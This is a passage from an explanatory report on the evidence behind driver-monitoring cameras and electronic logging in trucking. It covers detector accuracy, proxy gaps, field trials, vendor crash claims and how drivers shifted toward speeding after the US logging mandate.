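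Human review helps, and it takes much less time than watching everything because the reviewer sees 590 clips instead of 10,000. At 30 seconds a clip, that is nearly five hours' work. Review cannot recover the five real events that the detector missed. Its accuracy also depends on the reviewer, as the last two rows of the table show, and a reviewer looking at a blurred face in sunglasses has little more information than the model had.

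### When the label is right

A reviewer who correctly confirms that a driver looked away from the road may still have flagged good driving, because drivers also look away to check a mirror or watch a pedestrian who seems about to step out. Dontoh and colleagues point out that a camera facing only the driver cannot separate these glances from real distraction. The people who labelled their clips did so by watching the road and the cabin together. Software that labels a mirror check "texting" has made a detection error, but if it logs "eyes off road", the record is accurate and the problem is a proxy gap.

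Adding a road camera does not necessarily improve detection. Dontoh and colleagues stacked the two camera views into one picture and found that one model improved by about 10 percentage points, another lost about 7, and the most accurate one lost 2. They think the moving scenery interfered with models built to notice small movements, and that a system designed to combine the two views might do better.

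Helmet detection is also an imperfect proxy for protection, and it can miss problems that an inspector standing next to the worker would notice. Do and Pham's model has two labels, helmet and no helmet, so a helmet with an unfastened chin strap gets the same label as one that would stay on in a fall. López and colleagues acknowledge that their system may count a worker as wearing a helmet that is near the head but not properly on it.

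Hard braking is the best-known example. NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, explains in its employer guide *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems* that a harsh braking event may mean the driver "made the safest choice and avoided a crash", while repeated events over time may point to fatigue or distraction. It therefore suggests that the overall pattern may be more useful than isolated events. A fleet that adds up events into a weekly score follows only part of this advice, because the score captures repetition but still counts a good stop the same as a careless one.

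The threshold for "hard" braking is also a matter of choice, as *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety* notes. *Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use and Hard Braking Events in Older Drivers* sets it at 0.4 g, enough to stop a car from 30 mph in about three and a half seconds. Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Damage Incidents, Fines, and Fuel Consumption from Truck Driver Data*, used a manufacturer's setting of 1.5 metres per second squared, which is low enough to count a stop from the same speed in just under nine seconds. Trucks brake more gently than cars, so a lower threshold makes sense for them, but two fleets' counts of hard braking may be barely comparable if their thresholds differ.

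### Do logged events predict crashes?

A driver's events over a year can be informative even if each one is a poor guide to what happened at that moment. Cai, Yazdi and colleagues (2021), in *The association between crashes and safety-critical events*, analysed records from 31,828 drivers at one large trucking company, covering an estimated 2.3 billion miles. Each additional event per 10,000 miles was associated with 8.4% more crashes per mile and 8.7% more injuries. The link held within each business unit and type of driver, so it probably does not just reflect some drivers having harder jobs.

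Some events are much more strongly associated with crashes than others. One more alert for following too closely was associated with 3.3% more crashes, one more hard brake with 8.1%, one more intervention by the collision-mitigation system with 22.2%, and one more by the system that prevents rollovers with 50.4%. Motive's default weights, however, count following too closely more heavily than hard braking. This does not prove that the weights are wrong, because the companies may define the events differently and each instance of a common event is naturally less informative, but it gives a fleet a reason to check them against its own crashes.

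Driessen and colleagues studied 180 drivers at a Dutch transport company over two years. Drivers who braked harshly more often per hour also had more damage incidents and more fines. Harsh braking had almost no correlation with incidents in which the company recovered the cost from someone else, which the driver presumably did not cause. The drivers were already getting weekly scores through an app, so the link held at least with that level of feedback. But about half of the 420 incidents were scrapes while reversing or manoeuvring, and only four were rear-end collisions, so the findings concern minor vehicle damage more than injuries. Drivers of trucks with bigger engines also braked harshly less often, and Driessen and colleagues conclude that driving demands beyond the driver's control help to predict damage and fines.

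A smaller analysis, described in the University of Waterloo's *Speed identified as the best predictor of car crashes*, found that speeding predicted crashes but found no statistically significant link for hard braking, acceleration or cornering. Statisticians at the university searched 28 million trips recorded by insurers in Ontario and Texas, identified 28 crashes, and compared each crashed vehicle with 20 similar ones that had not crashed. With so few crashes, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence against braking as an indicator and better evidence that speed matters.

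The road itself causes some of the hard braking. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, used data that Google collects through its Android Auto software and found that roads with more hard braking have significantly higher crash rates. They propose hard braking as an early measure of which roads are dangerous. A driver whose route includes a bad junction will therefore log more events than a colleague whose route does not, and those events could lead to coaching for the driver or repainting of the junction.

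Ronald Knipling, a truck-safety consultant, rejects the whole approach. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, he argues that a mixed collection of logged events has no known resemblance to serious crashes. In an opinion piece, *Naturalistic Driving, Unnaturalistic Science* (2015), he adds that most of the events are abrupt avoidance manoeuvres and very few are crashes. The results from Cai and colleagues partly answer this objection, since drivers with more events had more crashes and injuries. But the results do not show that events and serious crashes have the same causes, and a driver who falls asleep and drifts off the road, for example, may never brake.

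Insurers and vendors report stronger links. The GHSA report, which carries the branding of Cambridge Mobile Telematics, a company that sells driving data, says that drivers with the highest rates of hard braking had expected losses 103% higher than those with the lowest. For speeding, the difference was 71%. The report also quotes a claim that the most phone-distracted drivers are 240% more likely to crash, as an example of what insurers show regulators. These figures deserve some weight, because state regulators examine the models and insurers lose money if they are wrong. But they compare the two ends of the scale, which makes any link look large, and "losses" measure insurers' money rather than injuries.

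Taken together, the independent studies suggest that event counts are a reasonable way to find groups of drivers, or stretches of road, with higher risk. They give much less support to disciplining a driver over a single clip. They also seem to cover only settings where nobody was paid to keep the count low, since no researcher reports such payments.

### A correct label is not a safer site

*Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a camera system in use. An Irish company with 40 staff built it after a preventable fatal accident. The software connects to a site's existing security cameras, and safety managers write rules for it, such as flagging a vehicle above a set speed or a person in a prohibited area. On average, it starts detecting events four to five weeks after the customer switches it on.

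The customers in the case study used the events to change how they worked. A British retailer reviewed its induction and training, and an Irish shipping group ran crane safety campaigns after the system revealed a significant risk from cranes at its ports. Neither needed to score individual workers. However, managers can act on accurate data without reducing injuries.

EU-OSHA also warns that safety officers may concentrate on the risks the system highlights and neglect others it does not capture. Managers would then have the same problem as the van driver, with their attention moving towards whatever the camera measures. A more accurate detector could even make this worse by giving managers more confidence in the dashboard.

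Detector tests can show how often a system's labels are correct for particular people in particular lighting, but not whether the system prevents harm. To learn that, researchers have to compare similar fleets or sites with and without the system, and observe what people do once the feedback starts.

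## Field trials of cameras in company vehicles

NIOSH ran the best-documented trial of cameras in company vehicles between April 2012 and July 2014. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) covers 625 drivers in 315 vehicles at 20 sites in 12 US states. The sites belonged to two companies, one that delivered goods to convenience stores in refrigerated trucks and one that sent technicians in pickups to maintain oil and gas operations.

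The cameras used motion sensors rather than AI, and recorded when a vehicle braked, swerved or accelerated hard enough. Each clip covered the 15 seconds before the trigger and the 15 seconds after. Trained staff at the vendor watched the clips and coded about 60 kinds of risky behaviour, from texting to driving unbelted. Each clip got a severity score from 0 to 4, and the main outcome was the share of clips that scored 3 or 4. The trial therefore tests the step after detection, when a light or a supervisor alerts the driver to an event, but not how well AI detects a phone.

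Bell and colleagues divided the sites into three groups and varied the feedback over four periods:

| Period | Group 1 (8 sites) | Group 2 (7 sites) | Control (5 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | Lights | Lights and coaching | None |
| 3 | Lights and coaching | Lights | None |
| 4 | None | None | None |

The lights, mounted near the rear-view mirror, stayed green during gentle driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. For the coaching, supervisors aimed to meet privately with every driver who had a severe clip that week, watch the video together and discuss it constructively. Of the 292 drivers who triggered a severe clip in a coaching period, 258 had at least one session on record, though at one site only 52% did. Every site, including the control sites, also displayed a weekly graph of the whole site's driving, without names.

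### Lights alone and lights with coaching

The vendor's staff coded these shares of clips as showing severe risky driving or an unbelted driver:

| Sites and period | Severe risky driving | Unbelted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback sites, before any feedback | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Lights only, before coaching (Group 1) | 7.5% | 19.4% |
| Lights and coaching (both groups) | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Lights only, after coaching (Group 2) | 6.7% | 25.0% |
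| Feedback sites, after feedback ended | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Control sites, period 1 | 12.6% | 31.2% |
| Control sites, periods 2 and 3 | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| Control sites, period 4 | 10.6% | 25.3% |

Severe driving fell by 43% at the coached sites, but also by 22% at the control sites, where no driver got individual feedback. The weekly graph may have helped, or drivers may have driven better because they knew the camera was there. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited coaching with the whole 43%.

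Bell and colleagues used odds ratios to compare the drops in severe clips. The odds of a severe clip are the number of severe clips divided by the number of other clips. Each odds ratio compares how much those odds changed from baseline in one condition with how much they changed in another. A ratio of 1 means the change was the same in both, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fell more in the condition named first.

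| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lights alone against control | 0.86 | 0.51 to 1.43 |
| Lights and coaching against control | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.82 |
| Lights and coaching against lights alone | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| After feedback ended, against control | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.60 |

Coaching with lights clearly beat lights alone. The effect of lights alone is uncertain, because the interval runs from a near halving of the odds to a 43% increase. NIOSH tells employers that there was no decline when drivers got only in-vehicle feedback, but severe clips in that group became less common, falling from 10.5% to 7.5%. That fall was not significantly bigger than the one at the control sites.

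The test may also have been unfair to the lights. They reacted to harsh manoeuvres, but the outcome included texting and driving unbelted, so a driver could text during a gentle journey and the light would stay green. Bell and colleagues suggest that lights might do better if researchers measured only manoeuvres.

The published odds ratios may overstate the size of the effect, though its direction is more dependable. The pooled clip counts give an odds ratio of about 0.72 for coaching against control, compared with the published 0.52, and about 0.51 after feedback ended, compared with 0.27. The published figures come from a statistical model that allows for repeated clips from the same vehicle, so an exact match is unlikely, but the gap is wide.

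The design also has a weakness. Feedback was assigned at random among the oil company's 13 sites but not among the trucking company's seven. Because supervisors coached site by site, the number of sites, 20, is in some ways a better measure of the trial's size than its tens of thousands of clips. The seat-belt figures suggest how much a few sites can vary. At the five control sites, unbelted driving rose from 31% to 40% and then fell to 25%, although their feedback did not change.

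Coaching also reduced unbelted driving compared with the control sites (odds ratio 0.18), but the difference was no longer significant once feedback ended. The reduction in severe driving, however, lasted through the final period of about three months. This suggests that drivers had learned something and were not merely anticipating the next meeting with a supervisor, although the cameras were still recording them.

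Bell and colleagues did not know what rewards or penalties the two companies attached to the clips. The trial is good evidence for coaching, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same clips decided a bonus. The researchers also excluded collisions, which the vendor did not grade because of concerns about legal liability.

### When drivers learn to "drive softer"

Researchers often evaluate cameras by counting the clips they record. Bell and colleagues explain why this can be misleading when a jolt triggers the recording. Drivers learn to "drive softer" and set off the camera less often, but they may not change their other behavior.

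Suppose a fleet's cameras record 100 clips in a month, 30 of which show a driver using a phone. The fleet starts coaching, and drivers brake and corner more gently but use their phones as much as before. The cameras now record 60 clips, and 18 show phone use.

| | Before | After, softer driving only | After, softer driving and half the phone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips recorded | 100 | 60 | 60 |
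| Clips showing phone use | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| Fall in phone clips | | 40% | 70% |
| Share of clips showing phone use | 30% | 30% | 15% |

A manager who looks only at the count would report a 40% fall in phone use when phone use had not changed, and a 70% fall when drivers had cut it by half. The share measures the change correctly in both cases. Softer driving may still be worthwhile, since drivers who brake hard less often tend to have fewer crashes, but in the first case the fleet would have improved only its braking.

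The vendor already changed the trigger's sensitivity from time to time for its ordinary customers, so that clips kept arriving as drivers adapted. This gives supervisors a steady supply of video for coaching, but it makes the number of clips a poor measure of progress, because a fleet could drive much more gently and still record as many clips as before. If the fleet paid a bonus for few events, the standard its drivers had to meet would keep changing.

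For the trial, Bell and colleagues asked the vendor for a separate stream of clips with a fixed threshold, so that the measure stayed the same throughout. They set the threshold lower than usual, at 0.236 g for hard braking in a medium-duty truck, which means losing about 5 mph every second. Each day, the system randomly picked one clip per vehicle from those that crossed the threshold. A truck with 20 triggers in a day therefore counted no more than a truck with one, so the outcome depended on what drivers were doing in the clips and not on how many clips they triggered.

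The share of clips that show phone use can also rise or fall when phone use hasn't changed. If two drivers each trigger 50 clips, and one is using a phone in 10% of them and the other in 50%, the overall share is 30%. If the first driver then learns to drive so smoothly that the camera never triggers, the share rises to 50%, though neither driver uses a phone more often. The share can fall if drivers start leaving longer gaps to the vehicle ahead. Drivers on the phone often look up late and brake hard, so longer gaps will reduce phone clips faster than other clips.

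A modern AI camera can record phone use without a jolt to trigger it, which removes much of this problem. But the number of phone events recorded in a fleet will still jump or drop if the vendor updates the detection model or the employer changes a setting, and drivers can learn to hold the phone lower. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier study of ambulance crews by Levick and Swanson, in which a sensor recorded whether the seat belt was fastened. Levick and Swanson acknowledged that drivers may have fooled the sensor by buckling the belt behind their backs.

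Blocked views may also have biased the NIOSH result. Of the 73,099 clips sampled, 11,711 (16%) had a fully or partly obstructed view of the driver or the road, and the researchers dropped them because they couldn't be coded properly. Bell and colleagues attributed the obstructions to misaligned cameras. Dropping the clips did no harm if they were like the rest, but any driver who moved a camera aside probably had a reason, so the dropped clips may have shown different behavior.

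Blocked cameras could explain part of the improvement, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 clips from the coaching periods were blocked and that none were blocked at the start. At the trial's rate of 6%, about 50 of the 840 visible clips would be severe. If 20% of the blocked clips were also severe, the true rate would be about 8%, and half of the improvement would vanish. To erase all of it, about 34% of the blocked clips would have to be severe, nearly six times the rate in the visible ones, which seems unlikely. The comparison with the control sites would be biased only if blocked views hid more bad driving at the coached sites than at the others. Still, overseers who see a falling event rate should check whether the number of unusable clips has risen.

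### Two carriers with no control group

Before the NIOSH trial, Hickman and Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested a similar system at two US trucking companies (*Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System*, 2010). The US regulator of commercial trucks and buses paid for the study. The vendor, DriveCam, supplied the cameras for free, provided the two fleets and coded the clips.

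For the first four weeks the cameras recorded events, but drivers got no feedback. For the next 13 weeks a light flashed at each event and managers could coach drivers with the video. Events fell by 38% at the long-haul carrier, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and by 52% at the local carrier, from 4.0 to 1.9. Both falls were statistically significant, but there was no control group, so nobody knows how many events would have disappeared anyway. The trigger stayed at 0.5 g throughout, about twice the force of the fixed threshold in the NIOSH trial, so gentler driving alone could have produced much of the fall.

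The local carrier had the bigger fall in events but barely coached its drivers. Only one of the 14 drivers there who answered a questionnaire about their coaching had watched the video with a manager, compared with eight of ten at the long-haul carrier. Managers at the local carrier mostly sent messages to all the drivers, such as a reminder about seat belts. Hickman and Hanowski conclude that some feedback and the knowledge of being monitored were apparently enough to reduce events. This seems at odds with the NIOSH result, in which coaching made the difference. The local carrier started with twice as many events and so had more room to improve, and its drivers may have learned more quickly what set off the camera.

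At the long-haul carrier, Hickman and Hanowski compared the 13 drivers who had watched a video with a manager with the 23 who had not. Events fell by 42% among the coached drivers and by 34% among the others, a small difference for groups of that size. The rate of severe events fell from 0.53 to 0.13 per 10,000 miles among the coached drivers, or 75.5%, but rose slightly among the others, from 0.05 to 0.07.

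Neither change was statistically significant. If each driver covered an average distance, 0.53 severe events per 10,000 miles is about six events among 13 drivers in the first four weeks. The later rate of 0.13 is also about six events, but over 13 weeks.

Numbers this small are vulnerable to regression to the mean, which also lifts a fleet's lowest scorers back towards the average. If 1,000 equally careful drivers each have a 10% chance of a severe event in any month, about 100 of them will have one in the first month. Their employer then gives those 100 a talk that has no effect. In the second month about ten of them have a severe event, so the talk appears to have worked for 90% of them. Among the 900 drivers who didn't get the talk, the number with a severe event rises from none to about 90. The employer would conclude that coaching works and that drivers who don't get it become worse.

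The long-haul carrier's figures show the same pattern, a steep fall among the coached drivers and a small rise among the rest. They do not prove that luck was responsible, because managers could not see the clips from the first four weeks and so may not have chosen drivers because of a bad start. But the 13 coached drivers began with ten times the severe-event rate of their colleagues, based on only about six events, so some of that gap was probably bad luck.

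Collisions are rarer still. The two carriers together had three in the first four weeks and four in the next 13, a 66% fall in collisions per mile. If one of the first three had happened in the later period, the fall would have been 36%.

### Alarms for drowsy drivers

Trials of drowsiness cameras test automatic alerts differently, because the alarm responds to the same events that researchers count. A large Australian freight company introduced such a system between 2011 and 2015. Its cameras tracked drivers' eyelids, and staff at the manufacturer, Seeing Machines, checked three seconds of video of each event. In the first phase, the system recorded events silently. In the second, it sounded an alarm and shook the driver's seat. In the third, the staff also told the company, which could advise the driver to take a break or send a replacement.

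Researchers at Monash University found that fatigue events per hour of driving fell by 66% with an alarm alone and by 94% when the company also got a call. *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), an earlier study using the same technology, covered 49 trucks at three long-haul companies in South Africa over five months, and fatigue events fell by about 93%.

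These reductions are much larger than any in the NIOSH trial, and the alarm alone did far more than NIOSH's lights. One likely reason is that a shaking seat wakes a driver who is nodding off, whereas a light that flashes after a hard brake comes too late to help. A company that takes a tired driver off the road also deals with the danger directly, whatever the driver thinks of a score.

The Australian result has weaknesses. Seeing Machines paid for the research, and one of the researchers had become its chief scientist. The study had no control group, and the company already had a strong safety programme that it may have improved over the same years. Only 16 of the study's 342 trucks took part in the silent phase, although a separate analysis of those 16 produced much the same result. The researchers had no crash data.

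They also could not rule out that some drivers avoided detection. The system discards frames in which it can't track the eyelids, and certain sunglasses block the tracking. If drivers who dreaded a call from the office had started wearing them, the event count would have fallen even if no one was less tired. Nothing suggests that this happened often enough to explain a 94% fall, but the share of driving time that the system could not read would be better evidence than the event count.

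Alerts about the road can also work. TREDS, a driving-safety programme at the University of California San Diego, describes a study of automatic in-cab warnings for truck drivers approaching highway work zones in California. The study covered more than 228,000 vehicle visits to 4,080 work zones, and drivers who got the alert slowed down significantly more than a control group. The alert comes before the danger and gives drivers a single useful action to take. Slowing down at a work zone is also close to the real goal, so drivers have little opportunity to satisfy the measure without becoming safer. The study used no driver-facing camera and measured speed, not crashes.

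Other evidence suggests that a person changes habits such as speeding more effectively than an alert does. In a Virginia Tech study reported by Claims Journal, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%. Andrew Miller, a research associate at Virginia Tech, said that the monitoring systems were not necessarily effective by themselves, but that behaviour changed once fleets added "some sort of accountability". This could be a supportive conversation or a threat. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* quotes University of Arkansas researchers who think that the technology helps when it supports coaching, and that poor use can lead drivers to avoid it.

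The trials suggest that an alarm can interrupt a dangerous moment, such as a driver falling asleep, but that changing a driver's habits usually takes coaching from a person. The evidence for coaching comes mainly from the NIOSH trial, however, because the local carrier in Hickman and Hanowski's study had a bigger fall in events with hardly any coaching.

### What vendors report

Independent trials of the newest AI cameras are scarce. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025), Virginia Tech researchers compared AI dashcams from Motive, Samsara and Lytx, which now sells DriveCam. They tested whether each system detected unsafe behaviour and asked heavy-vehicle drivers for their opinions, but did not measure crashes. Most claims about crashes come from vendors and their customers.

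The most prominent trial is Samsara's. *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams* describes an analysis of 2,600 fleets, in which those that used dual-facing AI cameras, in-cab alerts and coaching had 73% fewer crashes after 30 months. CV Show News' *AI-enabled fleets reduce crash rates by nearly 75%* (2025) puts the reduction at 75%, nearly twice the typical reduction among Samsara customers.

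If customers typically saw crashes fall by about 40%, the full package should be judged by how much it added to that, rather than by the total fall. Going from 100 crashes to 25 is much better than going from 100 to 60, so the package could still be valuable. But Samsara did not choose at random which fleets got it. A company that buys every feature and coaches its drivers for two and a half years probably takes safety more seriously than one that buys a camera and ignores it, and might have improved faster anyway.

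Cancellations can also distort the figures. Suppose 100 fleets install cameras. Sixty halve their crashes, and the other 40 see no change and cancel within a year. If the vendor's 30-month figure covers only the remaining customers, it will be a 50% reduction, although the average across all 100 fleets was 30%.

Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports Samsara's figures for the first six months, when harsh events fell by 48%, crashes by 37% and speeding by only 4%. Drivers seem to have changed their braking and cornering much faster than their speed, which is a reason not to treat a drop in harsh events as a measure of safer driving in general. The fall in crashes suggests that some of the improvement was real, if Samsara counted crashes in the same way throughout.

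Regression to the mean affects fleets as well as drivers, because companies often buy cameras after a bad year. Suppose a fleet averages ten serious crashes a year. By chance alone, it will have 14 or more in about one year out of seven. If it buys cameras after a year with 14 and then returns to its average of ten, it will report a 29% reduction, even if the cameras were never installed. Combining thousands of fleets averages out random variation, but if many of them bought cameras after an unusually bad year, the combined figure will still include their returns to normal.

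Shorter comparisons are even weaker evidence. Dohrn Transfer, a US freight company, reported 15% fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*. Comparing the same season is sensible, but a fall from 40 accidents to 34, for example, would be a 15% fall, and luck or a milder winter could easily account for six fewer accidents.

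Vendors also repeat the best numbers from independent research without their caveats. In an interview with Heavy Duty Trucking, Lytx vice president Del Lisk cited Hickman and Hanowski's study for a 75.5% cut in severe events. That figure comes from 13 drivers at one carrier and was not statistically significant. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier pilot in 37 short-haul vehicles, in which incidents fell 60% and crash costs fell 86% over three years. The pilot had no control group, and there was no report of whether the number of vehicles or miles had changed.

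The cameras may still prevent crashes. Vendors have far more data than any university, and the results from many fleets point in the same direction. But even an honest vendor's estimate is likely to be too high, because a fleet's commitment to safety, a bad year before the purchase and the loss of dissatisfied customers all inflate the measured benefit.

### The 2026 before-and-after study

The trucking industry is now trying to measure for itself how the cameras affect crashes. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) is the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, the main US trade group for trucking companies (Lockridge 2026, *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study*). On 17 June, ATRI (2026) asked trucking companies for safety records from before and after they installed driver-facing cameras. Data were due by 24 July, and ATRI had published no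 results by early December.

ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* asks each company for its miles driven and its crashes that involved a death, an injury or a vehicle that had to be towed. It covers the most recent full year before the company installed any cameras and a full year with cameras in at least 98% of its trucks. Counting these crashes is a big advance on counting clips, because the definition of a crash does not depend on the camera, its threshold or how softly drivers brake. The form also asks how many of the crashes federal regulators judged non-preventable.

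The design addresses some of the problems with vendors' claims. A fleet that buys new trucks may get automatic braking and cameras in the same year, so companies must say whether they had other safety technology, such as automatic braking or speed limiters, and whether they installed it before, at the same time as or after the cameras. ATRI also plans to survey companies without driver-facing cameras. If those companies' crash rates fell over the same years, ATRI could subtract that trend, as Bell and colleagues did with their control sites.

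Companies volunteer for the study, and those with good results have more reason to fill in the form. A company that tried cameras but removed them before they were in 98% of its trucks can't take part as a user. The year before installation may also have been a bad one that prompted the company to buy cameras. ATRI would do better to ask for data from three or more earlier years, which would show whether the last one was unusual.

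The form also has fields for the number of speeding, hard-braking, following-distance and lane-departure alerts in each year. It includes the trigger threshold only for speeding, so a drop in hard-braking alerts could come from a relaxed threshold rather than better driving, a problem that does not affect the crash figures.

ATRI may also be able to compare ways of using the cameras, since companies must say whether they use footage for coaching, discipline or both, and whether AI monitors behaviour. The form has no question about whether drivers earn a bonus for a good score.

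## What happened when US trucks had to log hours electronically

Researchers can check the effects of one national monitoring scheme against crash records that don't depend on the monitoring devices. In December 2017 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucks and buses, started requiring most long-distance drivers to record their hours on an electronic device instead of in a paper log. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed such devices years earlier, while most drivers who owned a single truck had not. Researchers could therefore compare drivers who were greatly affected by the rule with drivers who were barely affected.

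### A limit on hours, aimed at fatigue

The US has limited truck drivers' hours since 1938. A driver may now drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and must then take 10 hours off. The window normally starts when the driver comes on duty and includes time spent in traffic jams, on repairs and waiting at loading docks.

For decades drivers wrote these hours down by hand, and some cheated. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety first asked the government to replace paper logs with automatic recorders more than 29 years before the rule, according to its *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books*. Lee Schmitt, a driver for three decades, says in FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, "We drove what we had to do to get it there."

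The new device uses engine data to record driving time automatically. Drivers and employers can make limited edits, but neither can change the original record. Trucks older than model year 2000 are exempt, and so are drivers who keep a log on no more than eight days in any 30. Enforcement was light until 1 April 2018, when regulators increased the penalties for driving without a device.

FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The agency valued preventing those crashes at $572 million, less than a third of the rule's annual cost of $1.84 billion. The rest of the expected benefit was $2.4 billion in paperwork savings, which exceeded the cost even without any reduction in crashes.

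The rule was justified as a way to reduce fatigue, but the device measures hours. A driver who lay awake at a noisy truck stop for the ten hours off can legally drive, and a well-rested driver must still stop when the time runs out. The device also provides little information about work done while the truck is parked, so FMCSA still requires carriers (trucking companies, including one-person businesses) to keep documents such as dispatch records and receipts. Without them, a driver could log three hours of loading as rest.

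### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested the mandate with records from about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among carriers that the rule hardly affected, here eight large carriers that had adopted the devices early, from the change among small carriers. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national rise in freight, should cancel out.

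Compliance improved a lot. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that the most serious hours violations, such as false logs, missing logs and driving past the daily limit, were about 36% less frequent soon after the mandate than before it, and more than 50% less frequent under strict enforcement. Among single-truck carriers, the share of inspections that found such a violation fell from 10.6% to 8.0% and then to 6.0%. Large carriers had few violations to begin with and barely changed.

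Part of this fall is automatic, because drivers can't easily falsify a log when the engine supplies the data. But inspectors must have missed many false paper logs, so the true improvement may be bigger than the recorded one.

Unsafe-driving violations, however, rose. These include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, which the logging devices were not meant to police. Single-truck carriers averaged 248 of these violations a week between January and August 2017 and 356 in the same months of 2018, a rise of 43%. The rise was 18.6% for carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5% for large carriers.

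Compared with the eight large carriers, single-truck carriers are estimated to have had 26% more unsafe-driving violations and 43% fewer hours violations after the change, according to a University of Arkansas summary of the published results. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology.

### Why a fixed clock makes drivers hurry

Most long-distance drivers earn money by the mile. Suppose a driver averages 60 mph and needs no breaks. If the driver waits up to three hours, the 14-hour window still leaves time for all 11 hours of driving, or 660 miles. If the wait is five hours, only nine hours are left, or 540 miles. The driver can recover 90 of the 120 lost miles by driving at 70 mph.

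With a paper log, the same driver could have recovered all 120 miles by driving two extra hours at 60 mph and falsifying the log. Before the mandate took effect, the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned in a memo, reported in Transport Topics' *DOT to Audit Driver Cargo Loading, Unloading Delays*, that delayed truckers might drive faster to stay within the limits, or exceed the limits and log their time improperly. The device made improper logging much harder, but truckers could still drive faster. The multitask model predicts this kind of shift, because drivers put more effort into whatever is still rewarded.

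FreightWaves follows Lee Schmitt and his wife Lisa, who drive together, on a trip with 42,000 pounds of eggs. They came on duty at 9 a.m., but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them in Minnesota until 2 p.m. They then had nine hours for a six-hour drive to Iowa and arrived with two and a half hours to spare. Another three or four hours at the dock would have forced them to hurry or to stop before reaching their customer.

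Such delays are common. ATRI's *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024) reports a survey in which 52% of drivers hauling ordinary trailers had run out of working hours at a customer's site because of a delay, and for 15% it had happened more than ten times.

FreightWaves reports that drivers are expected to wait up to two hours without pay at each warehouse, but nearly all the carriers in ATRI's survey pay something after a long delay. At the median rate of $23 an hour, compared with about $28 for driving, an employed driver loses around $889 a year, or 1.2% of annual pay.

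ATRI left self-employed drivers out of that sum, and they probably lose more. Carriers take in about $100 an hour from an ordinary trailer, excluding fuel. The median charge for a delay is $50 an hour, and customers pay it in fewer than half of cases. A large carrier can spread that loss across its fleet, but the owner of one truck can't. This may be why single-truck carriers had by far the largest rise in unsafe driving.

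Some evidence suggests that waiting leads to faster driving. In ATRI's 2022 GPS data from nine customer sites, trucks held for more than two hours drove 14.6% faster on average than trucks that were not. Trucks also drove faster on the way to places that then delayed them, according to ATRI's *New Research Documents Substantial Financial and Safety Impacts from Truck Driver Detention*. ATRI infers that drivers know which sites are slow and hurry in advance. But the delayed trucks may have travelled on emptier roads or at quieter times, in which case the wait did not cause all of the difference.

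The DOT's inspector general later estimated that an extra 15 minutes at a dock is associated with a 6.2% higher expected crash rate (*Estimates Show Commercial Driver Detention Increases Crash Risks and Costs*). The estimate used waiting times from 2013, so the link between delays and crashes seems to predate the electronic logging mandate. FMCSA replied that the data were too limited to draw conclusions, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

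If the fixed limits on hours are the problem, loosening them should help more than improving the logging device. Scott and colleagues suggest more flexible hours, which would help small carriers most. Large carriers can often leave a trailer at a customer's site and collect a loaded one, while small ones have to wait. FMCSA has introduced two pilot programmes to study whether giving drivers more control over their schedules makes them safer (*Supporting America’s Truck Drivers*, 2026). It has also withdrawn a proposal for speed limiters on heavy vehicles, on the grounds that trucks slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard. Drivers can therefore still drive faster, which is their main way to make up time.

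### Did unsafe driving really increase?

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, found the opposite trend. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry in the eight months after April 2018, compared with the eight months before. He did not dispute the crash findings.

His comparison has problems. The earlier period runs from August to March and the later one from April to November, so they cover different seasons. The mandate was also already in force for more than three months of the earlier period, and any drivers who started to hurry in December would raise the "before" figure. Bryan ran the numbers in January 2019, when records from the autumn may still have been incomplete. The OOIDA Foundation, the research arm of an association of owner-operators that fought the mandate, says in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced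 crashes, study reveals* that states can take months to update their data. Missing records would make the later period look better than it was.

Scott and colleagues compared the same months in two years, which is the better design. But citations depend on police as well as drivers, so a campaign against small trucks could raise them without any change in driving. The researchers adjusted for the number of inspections, which partly addresses this problem.

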